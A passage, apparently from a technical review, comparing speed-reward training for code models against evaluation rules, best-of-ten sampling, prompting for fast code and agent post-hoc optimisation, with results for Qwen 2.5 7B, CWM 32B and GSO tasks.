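| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The original and capped rules suit different purposes. A company that can't tolerate a single very slow routine has reason to prefer the original rule, while the capped rule better suits someone interested in typical performance. A claimed gain is most convincing when it appears under both rules.

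Chambon and colleagues ran a check of this kind on versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, using 60 combinations of time limits, rankings and test filters. The version trained to rank in the fastest half of human solutions was within one point of the best score on 58 of them. The version trained with time limits taken from the best 80 per cent of human solutions had scored almost as well at p50, but it was within one point of the best score on only 16 combinations. Weaker versions also tended to score better under rules that resembled their training reward, which is a reason to evaluate a model with a rule it was not trained on.

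### Sampling many programs and keeping the fastest

A speed reward would be unnecessary if users could get equally fast code from a model trained only for correctness. The simplest way to try is to generate many programs, time them and keep the fastest correct one. This didn't close the gap between the models in the LiveCodeBench comparison. When both had 20 attempts, the fastest program from the speed-trained CWM 32B still beat the other model's fastest about two thirds of the time.

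That comparison gives the speed-trained model 20 attempts as well, however. Someone choosing between the two approaches would rather know how one attempt by the speed-trained model compares with many by the other. The scores of Qwen 2.5 7B on the contest problems give an answer:

| Training | p50, one attempt | p50, best of ten | p30, one attempt | p30, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, original tests | 18.0% | 41.1% | 7.7% | 22.9% |
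| Correctness only, added tests | 20.6% | 47.2% | 9.3% | 28.2% |
| Single bar | 31.3% | 56.1% | 19.1% | 42.7% |

Ten attempts by either correctness-only model beat one attempt by the speed-trained model. The objection is therefore right when the user can generate that many programs and recognise the best one. Recognising it takes correctness tests, large inputs and reliable timings for each new task, which most users don't have. Ten attempts also use ten times as many tokens on every task, whereas the large tests and speed reward only lengthen the initial training, by about a quarter. Ten attempts by the speed-trained model gave the best results of all, so the two methods work well together.

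### Asking for speed or optimising afterwards

Asking for fast code takes almost no effort, but in Jing and colleagues' experiment the request did not make up for the missing speed reward. The experiment doesn't show how much the request helped, because every model received it. A strong model may gain more from it than Qwen3-32B did.

An agent can also optimise a program after it is written, and the evidence on this is more favourable to the objection. The researchers who checked the project benchmarks examined ten public sets of results on the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that had proved reliable. At least one agent matched or beat the expert on 384 of these tasks, and at least one made the code faster than the original on 449. Taking the best of ten results is a generous standard, though. On GSO as a whole, the best of the eight models in the ranking table matched the expert on only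 41 per cent of tasks.

On the 66 tasks where no agent matched the expert, the best result typically reached 85 to 88 per cent of the expert's speed-up. In about half of these cases, the agent used the same general kind of optimisation as the expert, but often less thoroughly. More measurement and more attempts might close much of that gap.

Optimising afterwards makes most sense for code that runs often enough to justify the agent's work, and it needs a realistic workload to measure the code on. It doesn't help with the many small programs that nobody will profile. The agents' success also doesn't show that speed rewards are unnecessary in training, because developers may have used such rewards to train the underlying models.
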